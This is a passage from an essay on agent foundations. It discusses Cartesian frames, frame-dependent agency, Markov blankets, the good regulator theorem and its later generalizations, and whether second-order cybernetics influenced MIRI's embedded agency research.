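A is the set of options for the agent, and E is the set of options for the environment. The function takes one option from each and returns the world that results, which we write as a · e. In Garrabrant's simplest example, someone decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather. The rows are her options:

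| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella in the rain | Umbrella in the sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the sun |

We can exchange the rows and columns:

| | Umbrella | No umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the rain |
| Sun | Umbrella in the sun | No umbrella in the sun |

Now the weather is the "agent", choosing between rain and sun, and the woman is its environment. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) define this swap by the equation e ⋆ a = a · e and call the result the dual of the original frame. Every frame has a dual, so the formalism alone doesn't determine which side is the agent.

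Garrabrant's definition of control doesn't select it either. An agent can ensure a fact if the fact is true in every world in at least one of its rows, and can prevent the fact if it is false in every world in at least one row. The agent controls the fact if it can do both. The woman controls whether she carries an umbrella, and the weather controls whether it rains. Suppose she gets wet only if it rains and she has no umbrella. She can ensure that she stays dry by carrying one, and the weather can ensure it by being sunny. The woman and the weather are exactly alike on this measure, because neither can ensure that she gets wet, which takes both rain and no umbrella.

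The woman and the weather differ once she can look out of the window first. She then has four options: to carry the umbrella always, never, only in rain or only in sun. In Garrabrant's terms, an agent can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has an option that follows one when the fact is true and the other when it is false. The woman can now observe whether it is raining. If we swap the rows and columns of this larger table to make the weather the agent, the weather can't observe whether she has an umbrella, because it has no option such as "rain only if she leaves it at home". This is a good reason to call the woman the agent, but the definition of a frame still allows us to choose the weather.

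Garrabrant also proved that an agent can't both observe and control the same fact if the environment has at least one option. If the woman could observe whether she was carrying an umbrella before deciding whether to carry it, she would need an option that meant "carry it if I'm not carrying it, and don't if I am". No outcome could satisfy this, just as no printed route was right for the road builders. The theorem gives an exact form to part of Spencer-Brown's division between seer and seen. But some facts fall on neither side of that division. For example, the woman can neither control whether she stays dry nor observe it before she chooses.

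A frame doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. Garrabrant assumes that the agent can choose freely among its rows, and he doesn't try to say what it will or should do. The table therefore already includes a row for taking the ten dollars, whereas Emmy has to work out what would happen in a case that her own program may rule out.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system's agency can only be measured relative to a frame of reference. They adopt four conditions for agency, largely from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each condition depends on a choice that the system doesn't settle.

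Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A programmer can likewise treat a whole neural network as the agent or only its last few layers, and this choice can change which policy is optimal. An obvious objection is that a person and a person with a stick are different things. They also differ in weight, and nobody concludes from this that weight is relative to a frame. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and don't rely on the boundary alone to make their case.

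**The source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues developed a way to identify agents in a causal model, but whether it finds one depends on which variables the model includes. Some choices of variables are better than others. If we left out the wrecking ball, identical walls would sometimes stand and sometimes fall for no apparent reason, so the list of variables would fail Ashby's test. The premise is convincing only where two lists give equally good predictions but different answers about whether there is an agent.

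A system's behaviour alone does not determine its goal, which is a well-known difficulty in inferring goals. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, every action is equally good, so this reward is consistent with anything the system does. We could also say that a broken thermostat with its output stuck at 20° has the goal of setting 20°, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Abel and colleagues conclude that we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether it is useful to describe the system as having goals.

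But a further principle need not be arbitrary. The zero reward fits all behaviour because it predicts nothing, which is an ordinary reason to reject it. We can also tell a working thermostat from the stuck one by opening a window in winter, since only the working one will turn on the heater. The premise is stronger for borderline cases, because no experiment settles how useful talk of goals has to be before a system really has a goal.

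A thermostat changes its output when the room cools, but it never changes its rule. It is adaptive if "adaptive" means that its output depends on its input, but not if it means that its rule changes with experience. The difference seems to be due to an ambiguous word rather than a relative fact, because each meaning gives a definite answer.

The four premises, even if all are true, don't support so strong a conclusion, because they concern nearly all agents, many systems or some cases, while the conclusion covers every measurement of agency. A rock might also fail a different condition in each frame and so not be an agent in any of them. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame, a proof and a principle for choosing between frames to later work.

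Physics has a rule for converting a measurement from one reference frame to another. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h, adding the train's speed to hers gives her speed relative to the ground, 105 km/h. Abel and colleagues give no such rule for agency. Garrabrant and colleagues define maps between frames, for example from a driver who knows two roads to a driver who has found a third, but these maps relate the drivers' options and don't convert a judgement about whether something is an agent.

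### Markov blankets

Some researchers hope to find the boundary in the statistics of the world, without relying on an observer. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the values in the blanket, learning about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

For the old man's robot, the camera's readings and the commands to the motors might form a Markov blanket between its planning program and the flat. Judea Pearl introduced the term in his work on probability, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later used it to distinguish living things from their surroundings. Abel and colleagues mention Markov blankets as one way to specify a boundary.

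Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected in 2022 that a blanket in a statistical model is not necessarily a physical boundary. Whether the robot's camera and motors form a blanket depends on which variables the model includes. If a surge in the mains disturbs the planner while the robot is charging and also makes the lamps flicker, the planner's state carries information about the lamps that the camera and motors may miss, so the old blanket fails. Adding the mains voltage to the blanket may restore the separation, but somebody has to think of adding it, which is the same problem Ashby had with the pendulum. A blanket also doesn't identify an agent, because a stone's surface may separate its inside from its outside just as well.

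### Is a chosen boundary arbitrary?

The boundary can be called arbitrary because many different sets of variables pass Ashby's test. If the pendulum's angle and velocity predict its movement, so do its angle, velocity and colour. Someone interested in hygiene could ignore the swing and study the bacteria on the pendulum. Ashby himself said that we pick out the facts relevant to "some main interest that is already given", and that interest doesn't come from the pendulum. Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues likewise treat a system's beliefs as something an observer attributes to it.

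However, once somebody has chosen a question, the facts rule out most answers. Suppose the robot drops a pan on the old man's foot. A mechanic may draw the boundary around the gripper because she wants to know what to repair, and a court may draw it around the manufacturer because it has to decide who pays. Neither boundary is arbitrary, but either could be wrong. If the fault was in the planning software, the mechanic will replace a working gripper.

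Garrabrant takes a position between these views. He hopes to separate the features of agency that stay much the same under different descriptions from those that depend heavily on how we divide up the world. This is more useful than calling agency entirely relative or entirely absolute. Abel and colleagues are right that people choose frames, but "arbitrary" is too strong a word because the choice can turn out badly.

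An outside observer can draw the boundary differently for different purposes, such as repairs and lawsuits, but Emmy has to act on a single boundary. Suppose the two robots that run the same program play a game for points. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If each robot counts only its own body as itself, it will see that defecting scores more whatever the other does, so both will defect and get 1 point. If each counts both copies' choices as its own, it will compare 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperate.

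The two robots run identical programs, and this fact about the world favours the wider boundary. Some decision theorists would still defend the narrow one, because neither robot's choice causes the other's. Telling the robot that an observer decides where the boundary lies won't help it choose, because the robot is the observer and needs to know how to decide.

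## Which result from cybernetics do alignment theorists use?

To decide well, the robot seems to need a model of whatever it is trying to control. Cybernetics has a famous theorem about this, which alignment theorists have criticized and repaired several times. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that anything that controls a system as well and as simply as possible must be a model of it. Although Ashby gave von Foerster's laboratory as his address, the theorem belongs to first-order cybernetics because it has no place for the person describing the regulator and the system.

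Conant and Ashby wanted to show that model-making is necessary rather than optional. The designer of an airport's traffic control could then build a model of the airport without worrying that the work would be useless. They also concluded that the brain must model its environment because it acts as a regulator for its owner's survival, but their proof supports much less than either claim.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

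The theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which a fixed function ψ determines:

Z = ψ(R, S)

In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter fires at a pheasant. S includes the bird and the gun, R includes the hunter's brain, and Z is the result of the shot.

Regulation succeeds, on their definition, when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

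H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and three equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

Suppose S is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and Z = (S + R) mod 3, the remainder when we divide S + R by 3. Here are two possible regulators:

| S | R = −S mod 3 | Resulting Z | R = 0 always | Resulting Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
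| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The regulator that responds to S always gets Z = 0, so the entropy of Z is 0. The one that never responds leaves the entropy at the full 1.58 bits. A regulator that always got Z = 1 would also score perfectly, because entropy measures only how predictable the outcome is. A heater that kept the old man's flat at exactly 60 °C would score perfectly for the same reason.

Suppose the better regulator tosses a coin between R = 0 and R = 1 whenever S = 0. Z is then 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, so its entropy is about 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy, so the regulator would do better to choose R = 0 every time. The same reasoning shows that no optimal regulator randomizes between actions that lead to different outcomes.

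An optimal regulator could still randomize between actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex. Without it, each state of the system leads to exactly one action:

R = h(S)

In the theorem, "model" means only the mapping h. In the example above, h is quite a good model, since anyone who sees R can work out S. But suppose that Z = R × S and the regulator can choose 0 or 1. It should always choose 0, which makes Z = 0 whatever S is. Here h maps every state to the same action, so the regulator still counts as a model of the system even though its action doesn't depend on the system's state.

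The "every" in the title is also too strong, because Conant and Ashby allow that some optimal regulators aren't models. A forum post, *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022), calls the main theorem "correct but trivial", which seems fair.

### What a regulator has to remember

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) wrote that the theorem's original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. He objected that a regulator could just copy the state of a very complicated system and still count as a model of it, and that the proof assumes the regulator knows that state perfectly.

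Conant and Ashby discussed regulators that must find things out. A cow in an icy wind, for example, starts to warm itself before its blood cools, because its skin senses the cold. But in their proof, the regulator's action depends directly on S, so the regulator doesn't need to find anything out.

Wentworth therefore gave the regulator some data X instead of S itself. If X is enough to work out S, the original proof still applies, and the simplest optimal regulator acts as though it had worked out S. For cases where X leaves some doubt about S, he changed the goal from low entropy to high expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The regulator's action then depends only on the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's states given the data, because any two pieces of data with the same posterior give each action the same expected utility.

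This still doesn't establish that the regulator contains a model. Somebody else could have calculated the right action for each piece of data and given the regulator a list of answers. Wentworth ruled this out by adding a delay and a limited memory:

1. The regulator receives some data X.
2. It stores a memory M of that data. Memory is costly, so M must contain as little information as possible without making any later choice worse.
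3. New information Y arrives, which determines the task.
4. The regulator chooses an action using only M and Y.

For example, the old man's robot looks for clues in the morning about whether he will be out that afternoon:

| Morning clue | Probability that he will be out |
|---|---|
| He packs a lunch | 90% |
| He orders a taxi | 90% |
| He polishes his shoes | 80% |

In the afternoon the robot has to decide whether to vacuum. It gains 1 point if he is out and loses c points if he is at home trying to nap, and it learns c only when the task arrives. If the probability that he is out is p, vacuuming has an expected score of

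p − (1 − p)c,

and waiting scores 0. When c is 1, the robot should vacuum after any of these clues. When c is 6, vacuuming scores 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 after the lunch or the taxi, but 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 after the shoes, so after the shoes it should wait.

The robot never needs to remember whether it saw a lunch or heard a taxi ordered, because both give the same posterior and the same best choice in every task. But if c could be 6, it has to remember whether the probability was 90% or 80%. Wentworth requires the possible tasks to be varied enough that any two different posteriors lead to different best choices in at least one task. He proved that, under this condition, the smallest adequate memory corresponds exactly to the posterior.

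That is a model in the ordinary sense, and the regulator needs it because it doesn't know what it will have to do later. But the result covers only regulators that choose perfectly and store nothing unnecessary. An embedded agent is usually too small to store the full posterior for its world, so it can't choose perfectly in every task, and the theorem doesn't determine what it should store instead.

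### Entropy with imperfect knowledge

When Wentworth switched from entropy to expected utility, he said he didn't know whether the result for imperfect knowledge also held for entropy. He thought the entropy version was "more like an embedded agency problem", because a regulator minimizing entropy can't choose its response to each piece of data separately. Suppose it produces Z = 0 whenever it sees a red light and Z = 1 whenever it sees a green one. Each outcome is certain once we know the colour, but if the colours are equally common, Z has an entropy of 1 bit. The best response to green therefore depends on what the regulator does when it sees red.

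Alfred Harwood explained the original proof in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) and settled the remaining question in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025). Suppose a regulator sees some data and chooses one action with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The outcome probabilities are then a mixture of those from always choosing the first action and those from always choosing the second. A mixture's entropy is never below the weighted average of the two entropies, so always choosing one of the actions does at least as well as mixing them. If the two actions lead to different outcome probabilities, one of them does strictly better than the mixture.

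Harwood used this to prove that the simplest optimal regulator bases its action on the posterior, even when it knows S imperfectly and chance affects the outcome. The proof didn't run into any problem of embedded agency, though he told a commenter "it would have been cool if it did". He also stressed that the result concerns the regulator's behaviour and doesn't determine its internal structure.

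The commenter objected that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling or learning anything, and asked for a practical case that the theorem covers. Harwood replied that the theorem concerned a toy model and that he was interested in agent foundations, not in building better thermostats. The objection is good, because a thermostat works by repeated correction and the theorem describes a single choice. Conant and Ashby had considered regulators that act only after an error occurs, but dismissed them as primitive.

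Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a more informative theorem in 2004, which *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains for readers interested in agent foundations. It limits how far a regulator can reduce entropy:

reduction in entropy ≤ largest reduction possible without information + I(S; R)

I(S; R) is the mutual information, the number of bits of information that R contains about S. When Z = (S + R) mod 3, a regulator that has no information about S can't reduce the entropy of Z. Reducing it from 1.58 bits to 0 therefore takes 1.58 bits of information about S. When Z = R × S, always choosing R = 0 removes all the entropy, so the regulator needs no information about S.

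The post compares these cases to noise-cancelling headphones, which respond to the incoming sound, and earplugs, which don't. The theorem applies to mediocre regulators as well as optimal ones. But the post treats information about the environment as probably necessary for a world model, not as sufficient.

### The observer returns

Artificial-life researchers have built many simple creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) account for these cases by redefining what it means to have a model. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment.

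They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. An agent in state x takes the action r(x). The environment moves from state y to a new state y′ and gives the agent a sensor reading s, which changes the agent's state to u(x, s). One step of the whole system is

(x, y) → (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

The observer then chooses a "good set", the combinations of x and y that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some of these combinations form a "regulating set", which the two machines never leave once they are in it. When the agent is in state x, the observer can say it believes that the environment is in one of the states that go with x in the regulating set:

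ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in the regulating set}

Even the commenter's thermostat has beliefs in this sense. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heater on if the room is at 19° or below, and off if it is at 20° or above. The old man wants the room between 18° and 21°. Two regulating sets give the thermostat different beliefs:

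| | Belief from a narrow regulating set | Belief from the widest regulating set |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | The room is at 19° | The room is at 18°, 19° or 20° |
| Heater off | The room is at 20° | The room is at 19°, 20° or 21° |

Both sets of beliefs stay correct as the room changes. With the narrow set, a thermostat that is heating believes the room is at 19°. When the room warms to 20°, the heater switches off and the belief changes to 20°. With the widest set, the sensor gives an exact temperature, but the thermostat stores only whether the heater is on. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget in this way, provided its new belief doesn't exclude anything that could be true.

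They proved that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied. The agent doesn't have to be optimal, avoid unnecessary complexity or have perfect knowledge. The proof is short because the beliefs are, in their words, the regulating set "in disguise".

The theorem applies so widely partly because it allows trivial models. A doorstop has one state and does nothing, but it can still be a good regulator of a door. Under the theorem, it has a complicated, unchanging belief about the door, though Virgo and colleagues agree that we needn't take this belief seriously. A detective's beliefs would change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues think the difference depends on how closely the agent's states are intertwined with its environment, but they don't provide a way to measure this.

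A more serious problem for a designer is that the theorem has her derive an agent's beliefs from its success. She has to know what the agent should achieve, how its environment works and which combinations it will stay within before she can say what it believes. The theorem therefore won't help her use the agent's beliefs to predict whether it will succeed.

On this account, the observer decides what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and which regulating set explains its success. Virgo and colleagues emphasize that these choices aren't arbitrary. For example, no regulating set can include the state in which the room is at 18° and the heater is off, because the room would be at 17° one step later. They also suggest that a theory might remove the observer by considering every possible set of choices, scoring the choices, or treating an organism's continued existence as its goal.

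Their view is close to Maturana's warning that it is the observer who describes a cat as having a representation of a bird. But the theory doesn't describe the observer, who is outside both machines, whereas von Foerster would have asked about her properties too.

### Models of the world in general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must know if it can achieve many different goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. An action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

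The agent pursues goals with up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who knows how the agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error no greater than

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5, n is 101 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most 0.1, and raising n to 10,001 lowers that limit to 0.01. An agent that can handle very long tasks must therefore have learned a lot about its environment, even if it often fails.

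The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the robot's arm picks up a sock with probability 0.7, and the robot will try ten times. It can aim for "at most r successes" or "more than r successes". When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance. A robot that chooses well will switch from "more than r" to "at most r" at r = 7, so we can infer that the arm succeeds about 70% of the time without examining the robot's program.

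Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned these probabilities. They tested their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

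They cite Conant and Ashby's theorem and Wentworth's criticism of it. They call the theorem influential but argue that it proves only that the regulator doesn't randomize. That isn't evidence of a model, because the regulator might take the same action in every state. They don't use the theorem's proof, so their result is more a replacement for the theorem than a repair of it. They also caution that their own theorem shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

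Later work has removed some of these restrictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state and may act at random. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) calls the good regulator theorem the "classical statement" of the idea that agents need world models. It then examines what an agent must remember when it hasn't been told which task it faces, an approach similar to Wentworth's. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that agents that do well on average across suitable prediction tasks must have a memory that supports prediction. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) returns to regulation and treats the regulator and the world as two coupled computers.

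*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says the original theorem has inspired many people but rests on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Researchers now seem to value the theorem mainly for the question it raised.

### Must a regulator model itself?

None of these theorems requires the regulator to model its own reasoning. Conant and Ashby define S as events in "the rest of the system", so S includes the hunter's gun but not his brain. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to regulate itself, as an animal does when it keeps its body temperature steady, but even then the model the observer attributes to the agent is a model of its environment.

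A designer can still count parts of the machine as belonging to the system. If a robot's arm is treated as part of the environment in Richens and colleagues' theorem, a robot that achieves enough different goals must have learned how often its arm drops things. Mick Ashby's robot, which notices that one of its two arms has failed, needs this kind of knowledge. But this is a model of the robot's body and doesn't include the program that chooses its actions.

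The theorems also take as given the result of every action, or the probabilities of its possible results. Conant and Ashby specify these with ψ, and Richens and colleagues with P. The theorems therefore leave the five-and-ten problem unsolved, as do reflective oracles and Cartesian frames.

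## Is there evidence that second-order cybernetics influenced embedded agency?

Some alignment theorists have certainly read cybernetics, because they cite the good regulator theorem. But that theorem belongs to first-order cybernetics, and Wentworth wrote about it three years after Demski and Garrabrant named embedded agency. No comparable evidence has turned up for second-order cybernetics, and other influences explain the work on embedded agency well.

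Even without citations, acknowledgements or shared teachers, a shared oddity can be good evidence of influence. If two students both write in an exam that Napoleon died on Malta, their teacher has reason to suspect copying, which she would not have if both had given the correct answer.

### The bibliographies

Demski and Garrabrant list 63 works. They include Löb on provability, the philosopher Robert Nozick on a decision puzzle about an accurate predictor, Goodhart on statistics, Nagel on the view from nowhere, and Hutter on AIXI. Neither this list nor the list of sources by topic that accompanies their 2020 revision includes Wiener, Ross Ashby, Mead, Maturana, von Foerster or any other well-known cybernetician.

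Their work grew out of an earlier research agenda at MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), which cites 56 works, again none by those five cyberneticians. Three people it does cite had links to cybernetics or systems theory. Claude Shannon, cited for his 1950 paper on computer chess, was a guest at the Macy conferences. I. J. Good, cited for his 1965 essay on "ultraintelligent" machines, belonged to the Ratio Club with MacKay and Ross Ashby. Anatol Rapoport, cited for a book he co-wrote on the prisoner's dilemma, helped found the general systems society that laughed at Mead's proposal. But none of these three works is about including the observer. Soares and Fallenstein also cite Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay on a supposed chess-playing machine, so they were willing to look well beyond recent mathematics.

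Soares's 2015 paper on world models cites 16 works, four of them by Ray Solomonoff, who devised the prior that AIXI uses. Orseau and Ring credit Solomonoff, Hutter, Shane Legg and Stuart Russell with the definitions they build on, and they borrow the contrast between dualism and physicalism from the philosophy of mind. Bensinger's sequence of posts uses Solomonoff's method as its standard example of Cartesian reasoning.

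The unusual vocabulary doesn't come from von Foerster either. "Vingean reflection", for example, means reasoning about an agent more intelligent than oneself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the underlying principle after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict such an agent. Demski and Garrabrant's phrase "an observer on the inside" sounds like second-order cybernetics, but they connect it with anthropics, the study of what you can infer from the fact that you exist to observe anything.

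### Where the problem came from

Solomonoff published a first report on his theory of induction in 1960, and Hutter extended the theory from prediction to action in 2000. The line of work that led to embedded agency therefore began 14 years before von Foerster distinguished second-order from first-order cybernetics.

Soares's paper develops the new problem from Solomonoff's. He divides Solomonoff's problem into three parts: which environments are possible, how to score a learner's predictions in each, and how much weight to give each environment. He then asks how each part would change if the environment also had to run the learner.

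One obvious approach is to limit the learner's hypotheses, for example to programs that take at most 1,000 steps per turn. The learner has to run many of these programs, so it needs more than 1,000 steps per turn itself. The world that runs the learner must take at least as many steps as the learner, so that world isn't among the hypotheses. In Soares's words, the learner would "assign zero probability to its own existence".

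He found a similar gap in Hutter's theory. In his "Heating Up" game, an agent can take one prize from a box, or do a very long calculation that would open the box and give it ten. The box destroys every prize if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. Hutter's theory can't describe this game because the reward depends on how the agent computes its action, not only on the action itself. Someone who understood AIXI and knew that computers produce heat could notice this without cybernetics.

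Orseau and Ring also started from AIXI. Once they had the environment run the agent, they could ask "Who is the agent?" and where the boundary lies between an agent and its environment. They presented these as new kinds of questions that the usual framework couldn't express. Cyberneticians had asked about boundaries long before, but Orseau and Ring reached the question by removing Hutter's assumptions one by one.

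Other parts came from decision theory and LessWrong. Ten of the 63 works that "Embedded Agency" cites are LessWrong posts. The card game in which Alice does better by never showing her card comes from a 2018 post by Garrabrant, and the post's title refers to a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. In Nesov's puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Someone who would pay on tails gains 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, but has no reason to hand over the money once the coin has landed on tails. The card game and Nesov's puzzle are both about whether to keep to a policy that was best before you learned something.

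When Yudkowsky discussed naturalized induction on Facebook, a reader asked why nobody had mentioned Orseau and Ring. Yudkowsky replied that he would still call their version basically Cartesian, because it kept the agent separate from the environment. These researchers were arguing about how far to move away from AIXI.

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on corrigibility (getting a machine to accept correction), decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection, world models and value learning. All six topics reappear in "Embedded Agency", where corrigibility, Vingean reflection and value learning come under robust delegation. Only subsystem alignment has no paper among the six. Demski and Garrabrant call their problems "largely a refactoring" (reorganization) of the agenda. They add that both sets of problems came from asking which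 aspects of real-world optimization seemed most confusing.

That is direct testimony about where the ideas came from, though people don't always know what led them to find something confusing. Hutter also supervised the doctoral work of Legg and of Jan Leike, who later helped solve the grain of truth problem. No similar teaching link is known between von Foerster's laboratory, which closed in the 1970s, and MIRI, which began in 2000 under another name.

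### Possible indirect routes

Second-order cybernetics could also have influenced "Embedded Agency" indirectly, but only if it influenced someone else's book that in turn influenced the paper.

| Possible route | Link to second-order cybernetics | Link to "Embedded Agency" | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel, Turing and von Neumann | Von Foerster and his colleagues used their work | Alignment theorists used it too | None, because this is a shared source |
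| Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* | Unclear | Yudkowsky admired the book | Weak |
| Varela and enactive cognitive science | Strong | Appears only in work after 2018 | Weak for 2018, better for later work |
| Winograd and Flores | Strong | None known | Very weak |
| Active inference | Mainly to first-order cybernetics | Some LessWrong readers knew of it | Weak |
| The *Whole Earth Catalog* | Strong | A shared region | Very weak |

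The two fields have common ancestors. Soares quotes a description of AIXI as combining major ideas of Turing, von Neumann and six others, and von Neumann had also taken part in the Macy conferences. He pioneered cellular automata, grids of cells that change by fixed rules, and used them to study machines that copy themselves. Löfgren later wrote about self-reproduction at Illinois, while Bensinger put Cai in a cellular automaton and Orseau and Ring put an agent in the Game of Life. Solomonoff and Ross Ashby attended the same workshop on artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College in 1956. These links make the resemblance less surprising, but they would have existed without second-order cybernetics, so they are not evidence that it influenced embedded agency.

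Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) is a popular book about self-reference that Yudkowsky has praised extremely highly. It may well have encouraged people at MIRI to work on Gödel's and Löb's theorems. But its central example is Gödel's theorem, which Hofstadter didn't need von Foerster to learn about. Showing influence through this book would require evidence that Hofstadter took something from second-order cybernetics and passed it on.

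Varela's work after the calculus of self-reference is a more promising source of influence. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), he, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch helped found enactive cognitive science, which holds that a creature's world depends partly on what it can do. Barandiaran and colleagues belong to this tradition, and Abel and colleagues adopted their 2009 conditions for agency. This connects Varela to researchers at Google DeepMind, but only in 2025, too late to have influenced Demski and Garrabrant in 2018.

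*Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), by the AI researcher Terry Winograd and the former Chilean minister Fernando Flores, draws partly on Maturana's biology to criticize the view that thinking consists of manipulating representations. Demski and Garrabrant's agents represent the world and calculate what to do, so if Demski and Garrabrant knew of the book's criticism, they weren't persuaded by it.

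Active inference is Friston's theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its errors. It can change the prediction or act. If you expect to be holding a cup of tea and aren't, you can drop the expectation or pick up the cup. Some expectations never change, such as the one about body temperature, so a cold animal has to warm itself. A thermostat works in a similar way, and Friston has cited the cyberneticist Ross Ashby.

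In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan interviews Kulveit, who has done much to bring the theory into AI alignment. Kulveit compares brains with large language models. When you move your hand, what you see changes at once. A language model's output can also change the world, for example when people post it online, but the model doesn't learn from the result, or learns only slowly. The feedback loop that brains have is much like the one von Foerster started from in his account of objects.

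Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many LessWrong readers follow, reviewed a book on predictive brains in 2017, so Demski and Garrabrant could have known the idea, but they don't cite it. In 2024, one of the 18 newest posts tagged "Embedded Agency" on LessWrong was about Friston's theory, and none had "cybernetics" in its title.

Gaian Systems' *Introduction to the Cybernetic Countercultures Intensive* describes Stewart Brand, who edited the *Whole Earth Catalog*, as a second-generation beneficiary of von Foerster and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch. The magazine was popular in the part of California where MIRI later worked. Many other things were popular there too, so this isn't evidence that MIRI's researchers learned von Foerster's ideas.

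### Comparisons made afterwards

Kulveit told Filan that much of what alignment writers say about language models as simulators or predictors is "the same concepts just given different names", and he called this reinvention. He was talking about active inference, not von Foerster, but his remark is testimony from inside the field that alignment writers can arrive at an older idea without taking it from the earlier literature.

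Alignment researchers have also begun to seek out work in cybernetics. The 2026 blog post *The Viable System Model & Multi-Scale Agency* draws on Stafford Beer, a British cybernetician who studied management. Beer divided any lasting organization into five functions: doing the work, coordinating it, managing the present, watching the future, and deciding what the organization is for. The post restates these in terms of active inference, with the aim of developing a theory of agents made of smaller agents.

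Beer's second function is relevant to subsystem alignment. Suppose team A is two weeks ahead of team B. Each team sees the gap and tries to close it alone, adding 5% to be safe. A falls back by 2.1 weeks while B moves forward by 2.1, so B is now 2.2 weeks ahead. If they keep doing this, the gap grows by a tenth each time. A shared schedule stops this. The two teams have the same goal, whereas Demski and Garrabrant worry about parts with different goals.

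The post's author admits to being "still an ignoramus in the cybernetics land", which would be odd if cybernetics were common background knowledge in the field. Beer's model is also about regulating organizations, so even this late engagement with cybernetics has little to do with von Foerster's observer.

Other writers apply the second-order label directly. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) describes a system in which a top layer of software supervises AI agents and can merge them, split them or change their resources. The paper calls this "reminiscent" of the observer in the system. But this observer is software, and the engineers who designed it stay outside the system. *Measuring the Machine* counts training from human ratings as close to first-order cybernetics, because raters push a model's outputs towards a target. It treats Constitutional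 AI, in which developers write down principles for a model to follow, as third-order cybernetics. In both cases, the cybernetic terms describe techniques that already existed.

Cyberneticians have also written about AI. Mick Ashby lists "ethical AI" and "ethical robots" among the keywords of his paper on abstract observers, and he intends his proposed third order of regulation for such machines. His attempt to influence AI came after 2018.

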